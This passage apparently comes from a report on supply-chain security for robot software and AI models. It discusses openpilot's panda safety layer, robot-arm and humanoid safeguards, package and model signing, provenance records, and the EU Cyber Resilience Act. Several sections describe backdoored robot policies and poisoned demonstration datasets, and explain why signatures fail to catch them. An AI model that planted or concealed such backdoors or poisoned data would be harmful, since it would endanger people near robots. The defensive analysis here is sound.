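That exception was reasonable, because official releases would not include the feature. But it means comma's extra review doesn't cover everything in the safety folder, and people who build their own versions are the most likely to use debug features.

Other changes wait even longer. In *HKG*, sunnyhaibin (2025) submitted code from a fork called sunnypilot to support a Genesis SUV. GitHub automatically labelled it as safety code. In March 2026 an automatic check replayed 260 recorded driving segments from 28 Hyundai models and found no change in behaviour. Reviewers still questioned a calculation that seemed unused, and a developer reported that the steering needed smoothing at low speeds. More than a year after submission, the change was still open. The replay was good evidence that the code wouldn't affect cars that were already supported, but it couldn't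 test how the code worked on the Genesis.

This is much closer scrutiny than rosdistro gives a new version of a motor controller. A patient insider like Jia Tan might still get past it. Someone adding a car could set a limit slightly too high and write tests that confirm the wrong number. Every line would run, and the mutation tests would pass, because the code would match its tests. To catch the error, a reviewer would have to know the right limit for that car. But an attacker would have to hide the change in a few hundred lines of code and some visible numbers, which offer far less cover than the compressed test files in XZ Utils did.

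### Rules for community versions

In the older post on the safety model, comma asked people not to change the panda's code. Its current rules let forks change the safety code if they don't use the openpilot trademark, keep and pass comma's full set of safety tests, and add tests for whatever they change. Whether or not they change that code, forks must not disable or weaken driver monitoring or the checks for excessive steering and acceleration.

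If a fork breaks the rules, comma bans its developers and its users from the company's servers. Banning users is harsh, since many may not know what their fork has changed, but it gives them a reason to ask. It also gives developers a reason to comply, because a fork that gets its users banned will probably lose them.

A ban takes away online services, such as viewing recorded drives, but the software still runs, so a driver who never uses those services loses little. Before banning anyone, comma also has to find out about the violation, which is easier when a fork's code is public. The trademark rule stops a fork with altered limits from presenting itself as openpilot, at least if its developers want to avoid being sued.

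None of this would stop a malicious fork. Its author could include a panda program with no limits and ignore both the trademark and the ban. The owner would install that program with the rest of the fork, much as someone who downloads a ready-made ROS container gets the security tools included in it. Malicious software that took full control of the device might also be able to replace the panda's program without the owner's permission.

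The panda therefore protects people from a bad model or faulty application code only as long as its own program is genuine. comma could lock the device to accept only programs the company has signed. That would protect careless users, but it would also prevent the experiments that attract people to openpilot and the changes that community developers need to make to this code when they add new cars.

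### Robot arms and humanoids

Many robot arms already have a safeguard like the panda. The manufacturer's controller limits the arm's speed and force and keeps it inside a permitted space, whatever commands the policy sends. These limits can stop a backdoored policy from swinging the arm into somebody's head at full speed.

But the harm an arm can do depends heavily on what it is holding. A 50-newton push, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag, is unpleasant from a padded gripper but dangerous from the point of a knife. Throwing food in a bin, as in the BackdoorVLA experiment, takes much the same speed and force as putting it on a plate. A controller that measures only the joints would also not detect anything wrong if the arm poured detergent into a coffee maker. A checker like PROTEA can help, but only when the robot has a written plan.

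Limits could depend partly on context. An arm could move more slowly when people are nearby, or use less force with a sharp tool. The controller would then need data on where people are and what the tool is. If that data comes from a camera and a downloaded detector, an attacker who tampers with the detector can loosen the limits, just as forged messages hid a stop sign from the QCar2. A laser scanner wired directly to the controller would be harder to manipulate, but it can't distinguish a knife from a spoon.

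A more basic problem with humanoids is that blocking a leg movement in the middle of a step may make the robot fall on someone. comma can block a suspicious command because, with a driver supervising, "doing nothing is always a safe option". Strict limits on a humanoid's speed and force can also make it fall, because a robot that has been pushed needs fast, forceful steps to stay upright. But limits loose enough to allow those steps also allow the robot to kick.

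A humanoid's safety layer could take over and lower the robot to the ground instead of just blocking commands. It would then need its own balance controller that works from almost any posture and on uneven floors. Testing values close to each threshold, as comma does, would no longer be enough.

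## Signing and provenance records for packages, models and data

The owner's choice of software matters more when a good safety layer is hard to design, as it is for humanoids. Security engineers propose that every package, model and dataset come with a signature and a checkable record of how it was made. ROS packages already have signatures, but the newer tools do much more. The best test of the proposal is how many of the earlier attacks it would have stopped.

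### Pinning a file by its hash

A cryptographic hash is a checksum like the ones APT uses, and nobody knows how to make a second file that matches a given modern hash. To pin a file, a user records the hash of the copy they tested and tells the installer to refuse any file with a different hash. Python's installer, pip, supports this, and NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* recommends pinning even when installing the tool that checks model signatures.

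A hash is stricter than a version number because one PyPI release can contain several files. Somebody with a stolen token could add a malicious file to an old version that people trust. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) reports that PyPI now refuses new files more than two weeks after a release, which prevents this attack on older versions.

Pinning is useful when a lab has tested a package and wants exactly the same one on fifty robots, but it doesn't help the lab judge the first copy. Ultralytics 8.3.41, for example, contained a cryptocurrency miner, and anyone who pinned that version on the evening it appeared would have pinned the miner with it.

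### Signing with a login instead of a key

In traditional signing, somebody has to guard a secret key for years, and the ROS team's expired keys show how hard that is for a few busy people. Sigstore, a free signing service, uses an ordinary login instead:

1. The publisher logs in with an account they already have, such as a Google or GitHub account. An automated release workflow can use its own identity.
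2. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account and expires within minutes.
3. The publisher's computer signs the file and throws the key away.
4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, where any later alteration would be noticeable.

The downloader tells the checking program which account to expect. IBM, for example, has users of its Granite language models check for a particular IBM email address. If a downloader accepts any valid signature, the check is nearly worthless, because anyone can sign a file with their own account.

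Someone who steals a login can sign as its owner. The log lets account owners find signatures they never made, but only if they check it. It also permanently shows the signer's email address, which a hobbyist uploading recordings from their kitchen may not want.

### Recording how somebody built a package

A signature alone doesn't link a package to its source code. For that, the service that builds the package can sign a provenance record naming the source and the build process. SLSA grades these records in three levels:

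- **Level 1:** A record exists, but it may be incomplete or unsigned.
- **Level 2:** A hosted build service creates and signs the record.
- **Level 3:** The service also prevents builds from influencing each other and keeps its signing secret away from the project's own build steps.

An attack in May 2026 showed why the third level matters. In six minutes, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). As in the Ultralytics attack, they got in through a pull_request_target workflow and altered the cache. They then took the release workflow's identity token from memory.

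SLSA (2026) explains that every malicious version had valid provenance, naming the correct repository and workflow. The records were accurate because the project's real release workflow had run the attackers' code. Provenance on npm, the JavaScript package site, reaches only SLSA level 2. A level 3 service would not have let one build alter another's cache. An alert on failed release runs might also have helped, since both runs failed when a test found a problem, but by then the packages were public.

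Even at level 3, SLSA doesn't cover malicious producers, and a package's level doesn't apply to its dependencies. Version 1.2 adds separate records about source code, which can show whether a change went through the project's required review. In the gripper example, such a record could have shown that nobody reviewed version 2.3.5, but only to users whose installer checked it.

Automatic provenance checks can block legitimate releases. pnpm, an installer for JavaScript packages, has an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested this rule on the latest versions of about 2,000 packages. The rule blocked 1.6% of the popular packages and 7.6% of recently updated ones, mostly because a maintainer had published a fix for an older version by hand.

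The rule would also have missed most attacks, because only 17.5% of the attacked npm packages in the study had earlier evidence to compare with. Among reconstructed attacks, the rule flagged 17 malicious releases, but in 15 of those the attackers had enough access that they could have avoided the flag by adding evidence.

Refusing any release less than a day old worked much better, keeping out 36 of 41 malicious releases. It would have kept out all four malicious Ultralytics versions too, since PyPI removed each within 13 hours. Waiting relies on other people installing the release first and noticing the problem, and it wouldn't have helped with XZ Utils, whose backdoor went unnoticed for almost five weeks.

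### Building the same file twice

A reproducible build always gives the same file, so independent rebuilders can compare their own copy with the official one. An intruder on a build server can sign a tampered package, but it won't match the rebuilders' copies.

Making builds reproducible takes a lot of preparation because compilers often write dates and folder names into their output. Liu and Tsai (2026) report in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that after about a decade of work, more than 96% of packages in one Debian release are reproducible in Debian's tests.

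A rebuild is only as good as its source. Debian could have reproduced the backdoored XZ package perfectly from the release archive, backdoor included.

Signing and provenance records are far less developed for trained models than for packages. People who run language models on their own computers often download a quantised copy, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. Someone other than the model's developer usually makes that copy, so the developer's signature doesn't cover it.

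Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantised models on the Hub in August 2026. None recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild a file and know that any mismatch with the published one meant a real difference. The publishers left out details such as the compiler and its arithmetic settings, which the file format has no field for.

The problem looks fixable, though. For four of these repositories, the researchers worked out the missing details and, on one type of processor, exactly recreated seven of eight compressed files. They also found a compiler setting that produced identical files on all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality. The study covers language models, which some robots use as planners. Developers who compress a VLA to fit a robot's onboard computer may well have the same problem.

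### Signing every file in a model

A checkpoint usually consists of several files, and an attacker may need to change only one. The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification covers them all with one signature, as Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The signing program computes a hash for each file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. It saves the result as a separate file, so the model doesn't change. Publishers can sign with Sigstore or their own keys.

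For pi0, one signature would cover both the weights and the small file of conversion settings, so tampering with those settings would invalidate the signature.

Anyone who fine-tunes a model has to sign the new weights. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that dataset providers, base-model developers and fine-tuners each need to vouch for their own part. Robot policies often depend on work from all three.

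### Listing what went into a model

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, with their versions and licences. When someone finds a flaw in Diffusers, a robot maker can search these lists for affected products instead of inspecting every product. An AI bill of materials adds the base model, training datasets and known limitations.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to generate AI bills of materials for 97,940 models on the Hub with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. About 73% gave a licence, but only 39% named a dataset. Almost all had something in the description field, but only 211 of the descriptions were meaningful.

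The score probably makes the Hub's documentation look worse than it is. The field for intended use was empty in all 97,940 lists, but some publishers surely describe what their models are for, so the tool must have missed those descriptions. A high score wouldn't prove much either, because the tool takes its information from the publisher, and someone publishing a backdoored policy could fill in every field.

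### A record for one fine-tuned policy

Suppose a university lab downloads a company's public checkpoint, fine-tunes it on three community datasets (opening drawers, stacking cups and folding towels) and publishes the result. A complete provenance record would contain the following.

| Part | What the record states | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | Version and hashes of all files | The company |
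| Each of the three datasets | Hashes of the recordings and instructions, type of arm, licence | The person who recorded it |
| Training software | LeRobot version, source code and hashes of all packages | The services that built the packages |
| Training run | Hashes of everything used, settings, machine, date, hash of the new weights | The training service, or the lab if it used its own computer |
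| Finished policy | Hashes of weights, configuration and conversion settings | The lab |
| Test results | Tasks, number of attempts, successes, hash of the policy tested | Whoever ran the tests |
| Bill of materials | A list of all the parts above | The lab |

No single signature covers packages, models and data. In an issue filed with the Sigstore project, ralphbean notes that model signatures, build records and bills of materials can share a format, and asks whether the model's signature should include the hashes of the other records. Including them would stop anyone from swapping in a different training record later, but the lab would have to sign the model again whenever somebody added a test result.

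A downloader can verify that their files are the ones the lab signed, and that the base checkpoint the lab names came from the company. They can check the software versions for known flaws. If the versions of the three datasets that the lab used are still available, they can download them, compare the hashes and watch the recordings.

If the towel-folding contributor never signed their dataset, the lab can still record the hash of its copy and sign the record. A downloader then knows which recordings the lab says it used, but has no confirmation of who made them.

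The downloader can't verify that the lab used only those three datasets. The lab could have added fifty poisoned recordings and left them out of the record. If the downloader retrained the policy and got different weights, that wouldn't prove the lab had lied, because training on graphics cards often gives slightly different weights each time.

A training service that met SLSA's level 3 requirements could sign the list of inputs itself, which would make hiding a dataset much harder. But many people train robot policies on their own computers, where nobody else can vouch for what happened. Similarly, Google (2025) says that model signing in general protects users on the assumption that the training infrastructure is trustworthy.

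### Who uses these methods in late 2026

NVIDIA has the most consistent model signing. It has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, since March 2025. Users see a "Signed" badge but have to run a free tool themselves to check the signature.

PyPI has the best figures for software. In 2025, 17% of all uploads included its provenance records, called attestations, according to PyPI (2025). More than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing. The main reason for this uptake is probably that maintainers have to do almost nothing. Sigstore explains that projects that combine trusted publishing with PyPI's standard GitHub component produce attestations automatically.

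Few users benefit directly from attestations, because their installers don't check them. Trail of Bits reported in September 2025 that 86 of the 360 most popular packages had attestations, but that neither pip nor uv, another common installer, verified them automatically. Until installers do, attestations are mainly useful to investigators.

The Hugging Face Hub does not appear to sign models automatically. It has had its own form of trusted publishing since 8 June 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026). People can also sign individual changes to a repository with their own keys, but in an older forum thread, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user found that the Hub didn't publish everyone's public keys, which made these signatures hard to check outside the website. Publishers can add a model signature themselves, as IBM does, but there seem to be no figures on how many do.

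The Hub could sign uploads for contributors. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, that signs each model during upload using the uploader's login. Contributors use the same upload tools as before. This would suit LeRobot, because its recording tool already uploads demonstrations under a Hub account. *Sentry* (2025) describes a system for authenticating datasets as well as models.

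LeRobot itself does not seem to have a signing step for policies or demonstrations. The ROS build farm signs packages, but ROS does not appear to publish provenance records or test whether its packages are reproducible. The build farm could probably issue provenance records with little extra work for maintainers, since it already compiles every package from a known release repository. Those records would show which code the farm compiled, but not who had read that code.

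### Applying the proposal to the earlier cases

The table lists the most useful of these practices for each case, assuming that everyone involved had used them and that users had checked the results.

| Case | Most useful practice | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROS build farm break-in, 2019 | Reproducible builds | Detected later | An outsider's rebuild would have differed from any tampered package |
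| Tampered SROS 2 tools | Signature | Prevented | The outside distributor could not sign as ROS |
| Ultralytics, first two versions | SLSA Build Level 3 | Prevented | The attacker could not have altered the release workflow's cache |
| Ultralytics, last two versions | Build provenance | Prevented | Direct uploads with an old token would have had no record from the release workflow |
| XZ Utils | Build provenance | Prevented | An archive built from the public repository would have lacked the script that activated the backdoor |
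| tj-actions | Hash pinning | Prevented | Moving a tag does not affect a project that has pinned the code |
| LeRobot policy server flaw | None | Unaffected | The flaw was in LeRobot's genuine code |
| Fake OpenAI model | Signature | Prevented | The account Open-OSS could not sign as OpenAI |
| Poisoned demonstrations | Signed dataset records | Detected later | The signatures would be valid, but the records would help find affected policies |
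| Backdoored checkpoints | None | Unaffected | The attacker publishes the model and can sign it |

Six of the ten attacks would have failed, but only under the generous assumption that users insisted on the right signing identity every time, including when they installed a ready-made container or followed a link to a trending model.

Signatures alone would have stopped only two of the attacks. Stopping the others would have required separate work by build services, maintainers or users. The protection works well against tampered software and impostors, but it prevents neither of the attacks that work through training.

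### A valid signature from a dishonest contributor

A valid signature shows who made a file, or at least whose account signed it, and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that its maker was honest or that the training data was clean. Whoever made the blue-cup recordings could sign them truthfully, and the recordings would pass every check.

Signing may deter people who have something to lose if others can trace their work, but it is less likely to deter people who can hide their identity. According to SLSA, its second level deters people who face legal or financial risk, such as employees who could lose their jobs. Signing probably deters research labs too, since a lab caught poisoning a shared dataset would lose its reputation. But Jia Tan contributed under a name that has not led to a known person, and anyone can open a Hub account for free.

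The better argument for signed records is that they speed up a recall. Martin-Jones writes in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that responders to the Ultralytics attack could audit the malicious activity because the project used trusted publishing and attestations. If someone discovered a poisoned robotics dataset, developers could search for its hash to find every policy whose record included it, along with any models later fine-tuned from those policies.

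This benefit probably justifies signing if the Hub does it automatically, since contributors would have almost no extra work. But a recall can start only after someone finds the problem, and a backdoor with a rare trigger may stay hidden for years. The search would also miss any policy whose publisher didn't list the dataset. A robot that had already downloaded a recalled checkpoint would keep using it until its owner heard about the recall and replaced the file.

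## Who must check: the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes manufacturers responsible for dealing with such problems in robots sold in the EU. It covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network and are supplied commercially in the EU, even if the company selling them is based elsewhere. Cars and medical devices have separate rules.

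The Act entered into force in December 2024, but its duties start in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report attacks on their products, including products they sold before that date. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027 and cover products that reach the market from then on, even if the design is older, as well as earlier products that somebody substantially modifies. The EU's legal database marks the Act as changed, but this is probably a correction rather than an amendment, because the current consolidated text has the same date as the original publication. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary from September, still gives the original dates.

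### Manufacturers, stewards and contributors

A manufacturer is anyone who markets a product under their own name. Manufacturers must assess the product's security risks, sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and list at least its main software components in a bill of materials. They must also exercise due diligence over every component they get from others, including free software whose developers have no duties under the Act. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *Client Alert*.

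Manufacturers must also handle vulnerabilities for as long as people can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years. The software's own developers may stop supporting it sooner. Support for the ROS release Lyrical should end in 2031, but a company that sells a robot running Lyrical in January 2028 will normally have to handle its vulnerabilities until at least January 2033. After 2031, the company would have to fix vulnerabilities in ROS or pay somebody else to.

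A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to particular open-source software intended for commercial use and keeps it viable. Stewards must have a written cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities that enforce the Act, and report some attacks, but they face no fines. An individual can't be a steward, as OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* points out.

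People who contribute code to a project they are not responsible for have no duties under the Act. According to Orrick, the European Commission's guidance of July 2026 says that whoever publishes the software and controls its releases is responsible for it. A volunteer who releases a gripper driver is therefore responsible for the driver, and someone who sends in a bug fix is only a contributor. The volunteer becomes a manufacturer only if they make money from the driver. Charging for it would count, but a donation link or optional paid support normally would not. The guidance is not legally binding.

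These exemptions address a fear ROS users had about the first proposal. In the forum thread *EU Cybersecurity regulation might make developing open-source software more difficult*, one user thought that Open Robotics could probably get the core of ROS certified, but that hundreds of individual developers and small research teams could not do the same for their packages. Under the final Act, people who give their packages away don't need to get them certified.

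### A malicious driver in a warehouse robot

Suppose that in 2028 a company sells warehouse robots in the EU that use the volunteer's gripper driver. A thief takes over the volunteer's account and releases version 2.3.5 with a backdoor, and the company sends that version to its customers in an update. A few weeks later, one of the company's engineers notices that the driver is contacting an unknown server.

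| Who | Role under the Act | Duties after the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who once fixed a bug in the driver | Contributor | None |
| The volunteer | Publisher of free software | None |
| Open Source Robotics Foundation | Steward of the core of ROS, probably; of the driver, unclear | Cooperate with authorities; report in some circumstances |
| Robot company | Manufacturer | Report to authorities, warn customers, inform the volunteer, fix or recall the robots |

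The company must send an early warning to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of learning of the attack. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

The company must also report the problem to whoever maintains the driver and share any fix it has written. This is a good rule for honest mistakes, but if the thief still controls the volunteer's account, the thief may read the report, and if the maintainer is another Jia Tan, the report warns the attacker. The company would therefore be wise to tell the ROS team too.

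The volunteer can choose to report the attack without taking on new duties. If the volunteer had planted the backdoor, the Act would still not apply to them, but criminal law would.

The foundation's position is harder to work out. The foundation, which calls itself Open Robotics, says it provides the financial, legal, technological and community structures that open-source robotics needs, including for product development (Open Robotics, 2026). That closely matches the definition of a steward, at least for the core of ROS. But the foundation doesn't govern the gripper driver or keep it going, and under the Act, hosting free software in a package index doesn't by itself count as supplying it commercially.

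CPAN, the archive for the Perl programming language, has a similar problem. Nilsen explains in *CPANSec comments to Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* that individual maintainers publish their own packages there, and that the volunteers who run the archive have neither the interest nor the capacity to do more than host them. The ROS foundation also compiles and signs the driver on its build farm, but it is unclear whether this would make it the driver's steward.

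Even a steward would only have to report an incident like this one if it affected systems the steward provides for developing the software. The 2019 break-in at the build farm would clearly have qualified, but a release through a stolen GitHub account might not, because the build farm would have been working normally. A steward must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, but only to the extent that it is involved in developing the software.

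Many packages have no steward. The Open Regulatory Compliance (ORC) Working Group, which helps open-source projects with such laws, believes most projects have none, according to heise's *Cyber Resilience Act*. For those packages, only the company selling the product has to act.

### Would due diligence find the backdoor?

The Act's introductory notes suggest four ways to check a component. A manufacturer should use one or more of them, depending on the risk:

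1. See whether the component has a CE marking, its manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU rules.
2. See whether it receives regular security updates.
3. Look for it in public databases of vulnerabilities.
4. Carry out additional security tests.

The gripper driver would have no CE marking, because the volunteer isn't a manufacturer. Its update history would look good, and slightly better with the malicious version. Vulnerability databases wouldn't list the backdoor, because nobody would have found it yet. XZ Utils would also have passed the checks on updates and known vulnerabilities in early March 2024.

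Security tests are more likely to work, but the company would need to repeat them for each new version. The Act requires regular testing of the whole product. If a part moves a heavy gripper near people, a regulator could reasonably expect the company to do more than check the part's update history.

The Act does more to settle who pays when a component is malicious than to help anyone find it. This could improve detection indirectly, because a company that might have to recall a thousand robots has a good reason to pay someone to read the driver's code. Many companies would have to change their habits. *Taking Stock of the State of European Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) Compliance* (Robinson, 2026) reports that 51% of surveyed manufacturers passively relied on open-source projects for security fixes, which volunteers have no legal duty to provide.

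### Checkpoints and datasets

It's unclear whether a freely shared checkpoint counts as a component. The Act defines a component as software or hardware, and software as the part of a system that "consists of computer code". The March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) explains that code generally means either instructions a processor executes directly or a program in a programming language.

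A safetensors file is not software on a literal reading of the Act's definition. A pickle file holding the same weights comes closer because it contains instructions. It would be odd if the law depended on this difference, since both files would make the robot move the same way.

The draft can also be read more broadly, because it counts software as part of a product if the product needs it to perform its intended functions, even if the user downloads it separately. A warehouse robot can't pick up boxes without its policy, so a regulator might well treat the weights and the program that runs them as one piece of software.

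The file's legal classification probably matters little for the finished robot. The company must assess the risks of the whole product, including risks to users' health and safety, and a backdoored policy is a flaw in the robot however the file is classified.

Whether a checkpoint counts as a component matters more for the steps before and after the sale. If it doesn't, the company doesn't have to exercise due diligence over it, list it in the bill of materials or report a backdoor in it to its publisher. A company that later searched its bills of materials for a backdoored checkpoint could then miss affected robots.

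A dataset is even less likely to count, because the recordings usually don't reach the robot. The company's risk assessment has to cover development, so a company that trains its own policy should arguably consider who made the recordings. The person who uploaded the blue-cup demonstrations for free would have no duties under the Act.

The EU's AI Act names data poisoning among the attacks that high-risk AI systems must resist, but not every robot policy will be in that category. The Commission has said it may publish separate guidance on how the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act fit together.

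### What the foundation has done

On 20 July 2026, Open Robotics announced a technical committee to create a security policy for the foundation, its governing alliance and their projects. A documented security policy is the first duty the Act lists for stewards. The policy must encourage secure development and cover how developers document and fix vulnerabilities. It could also include rules on who keeps access to ROS repositories, which the ROS committee was already discussing.

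A week later, the ROS committee's lead listed security officer as one of three roles essential to the project. One member was interested, but the role was still a proposal.

In the same minutes, the ROS PMC explains that this work is needed because the foundation has obligations under the Act "to publish known vulnerabilities to downstream users". The legal text is narrower. Manufacturers must publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed. A steward's policy must promote sharing such information among open-source developers, but the steward sends its own reports to the authorities and must inform users directly only about severe incidents that affect its development systems.

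The minutes are a short meeting record, not legal advice, and publishing known vulnerabilities would be good practice anyway. But a foundation preparing to publish every known flaw might overlook the need to detect an intrusion on its build farm and report it within 24 hours. It has some time to prepare, because stewards' reporting duties start only on 11 December 2027, according to Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

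A central policy may also be hard to apply. Rybczynska (2025), in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, argues that the law is written as if stewards impose policies on projects, while many projects write their own and get coordination and infrastructure from the steward. ROS maintainers will have to find the time to follow any rules the foundation's committee writes.

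### Voluntary attestations

Under Article 25 of the Act, the Commission may set up voluntary programmes for assessing open-source software against some or all of the security requirements. A package's developers could start or pay for an assessment, and so could companies that use the package, other users and public authorities. A manufacturer could use the resulting attestation in its due diligence.

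Supporters argue that the attestation programme would spare maintainers a lot of repeated work. If ten robot companies use the gripper driver, each may send the volunteer a separate security questionnaire. *ORC's Joint Statement* (Giacomoni, 2026) compares these duplicate requests to a "denial-of-service attack" on maintainers. A single attestation could replace all ten questionnaires, and the programme could also give the companies a way to pay for the project's security work.

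Maintainers may feel pressure to take part in a voluntary attestation scheme. If a company is choosing between two similar drivers, its lawyers will probably prefer the one with an attestation. The volunteer who maintains the other driver must then do the paperwork or lose users. The joint statement asks the Commission to avoid such indirect pressure on very small projects and independent maintainers. It proposes several levels of attestation, with free basic documents as the default, and says that the lack of a higher-level attestation should not imply that a project breaks the rules.

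Letting companies pay for assessments would probably help volunteers more than a free basic level, because even free paperwork takes time. An assessor would still have questions for the volunteer, but far fewer people would be asking. The details of the scheme were not yet available in April 2026.

An attestation for one release of a project would also be weak evidence about the next. The gripper driver could receive an attestation for version 2.3.4 a week before the thief published 2.3.5.

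### Who knows about the Act

The exemptions for volunteers can't reassure people who don't know about them. In the 2026 survey that Robinson describes, 66% of respondents were unfamiliar with the Act, up from 62% in 2025. In the United States and Canada, the figure was nearly 72%. *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the respondents as open-source practitioners. Robinson's summary doesn't say how many people responded, so the four-point rise may mean little. The survey also wasn't specifically about robotics.

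Uncertainty about the Act may lead some people to stop sharing their work. In December 2024, days after it entered into force, members of a mailing list discussed a maintainer who was considering removing a project because of obligations and uncertainty under the Act. One member asked who qualifies as a steward and who decides.

A volunteer who has never heard of the Act usually won't break any rules, but manufacturers have obligations under it. Robinson reported that 39% of manufacturers were still unaware of their obligations or unsure about them a few months before they had to start reporting attacks.
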